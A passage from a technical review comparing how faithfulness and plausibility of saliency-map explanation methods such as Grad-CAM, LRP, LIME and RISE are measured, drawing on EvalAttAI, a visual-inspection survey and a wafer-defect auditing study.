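*EvalAttAI* (Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) starts from earlier findings that robust networks, which keep working on noisy or manipulated images, produce more plausible heatmaps, but it does not measure plausibility itself. A likely reason for those findings is that noise hides fine detail, so a robust network has to rely on larger shapes that people also recognise. The heatmap then looks more plausible because the network has changed, and the explanation method may be no more accurate than before.

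The team compared an ordinary network, one trained on noisy images and a Bayesian one, which tracks the uncertainty in its weights. The deletion and insertion tests ranked six explanation methods in nearly opposite orders, with rank correlations of −0.83, −0.89 and −0.71 for the three networks. Grad-CAM, taken from the first convolutional layer, ranked first on insertion for all three networks and last or second to last on deletion. A ranking based on labels therefore could not agree with both tests.

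Nielsen and colleagues propose a test that repeatedly adds a faint copy of the heatmap to the image, without removing anything, and records how fast accuracy falls. On this measure, robust networks did not generally have more faithful heatmaps, though the Bayesian network did with plain gradients. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad ranked in the top two for all three networks on small photographs. But the gradient is by definition the direction in which a small change affects the output most, so this test favours gradients much as the window tests favour occlusion.

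### What the visual-inspection review concludes

*Explainable AI for Visual Inspection* (2025) reviews 75 studies from industry and medicine and finds that no method is best in all cases. It describes Grad-CAM and LRP as fast enough for near real-time inspection but coarse in complex regions. It reports that LIME, SHAP and RISE give finer detail and strong fidelity (faithfulness) but need more computation and are less robust.

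The point about computation is sound, but the point about detail applies more to Grad-CAM than to LRP, because LRP scores every pixel and LIME scores whole segments. The evidence on LIME's faithfulness is also mixed. LIME did well on deletion in the videos and on both removal tests for skinned kernels, but had almost no monotonicity on the voltage waveforms.

*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (Jia, Zhao and Li, 2026), a later study of classifiers of defect patterns on semiconductor wafers, supports the review's judgement of RISE with one reservation. When pixels were replaced with zeros, Grad-CAM's areas under the deletion curve were between 0.432 and 0.525 on three networks, while RISE reached about 0.1, a much better score (lower is better). However, replacing pixels with a blurred copy instead reversed the order of the networks, each paired with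 its usual explanation method.

None of these studies measures both agreement with labelled features and faithfulness to the model for plain Grad-CAM, LRP and LIME on the same detector. The grain study comes closest, but it uses Guided Grad-CAM instead of plain Grad-CAM. Knab and colleagues ran all three methods on their force-curve autoencoder and tested the explanations by altering the input, but they had no labelled features to compare them with.
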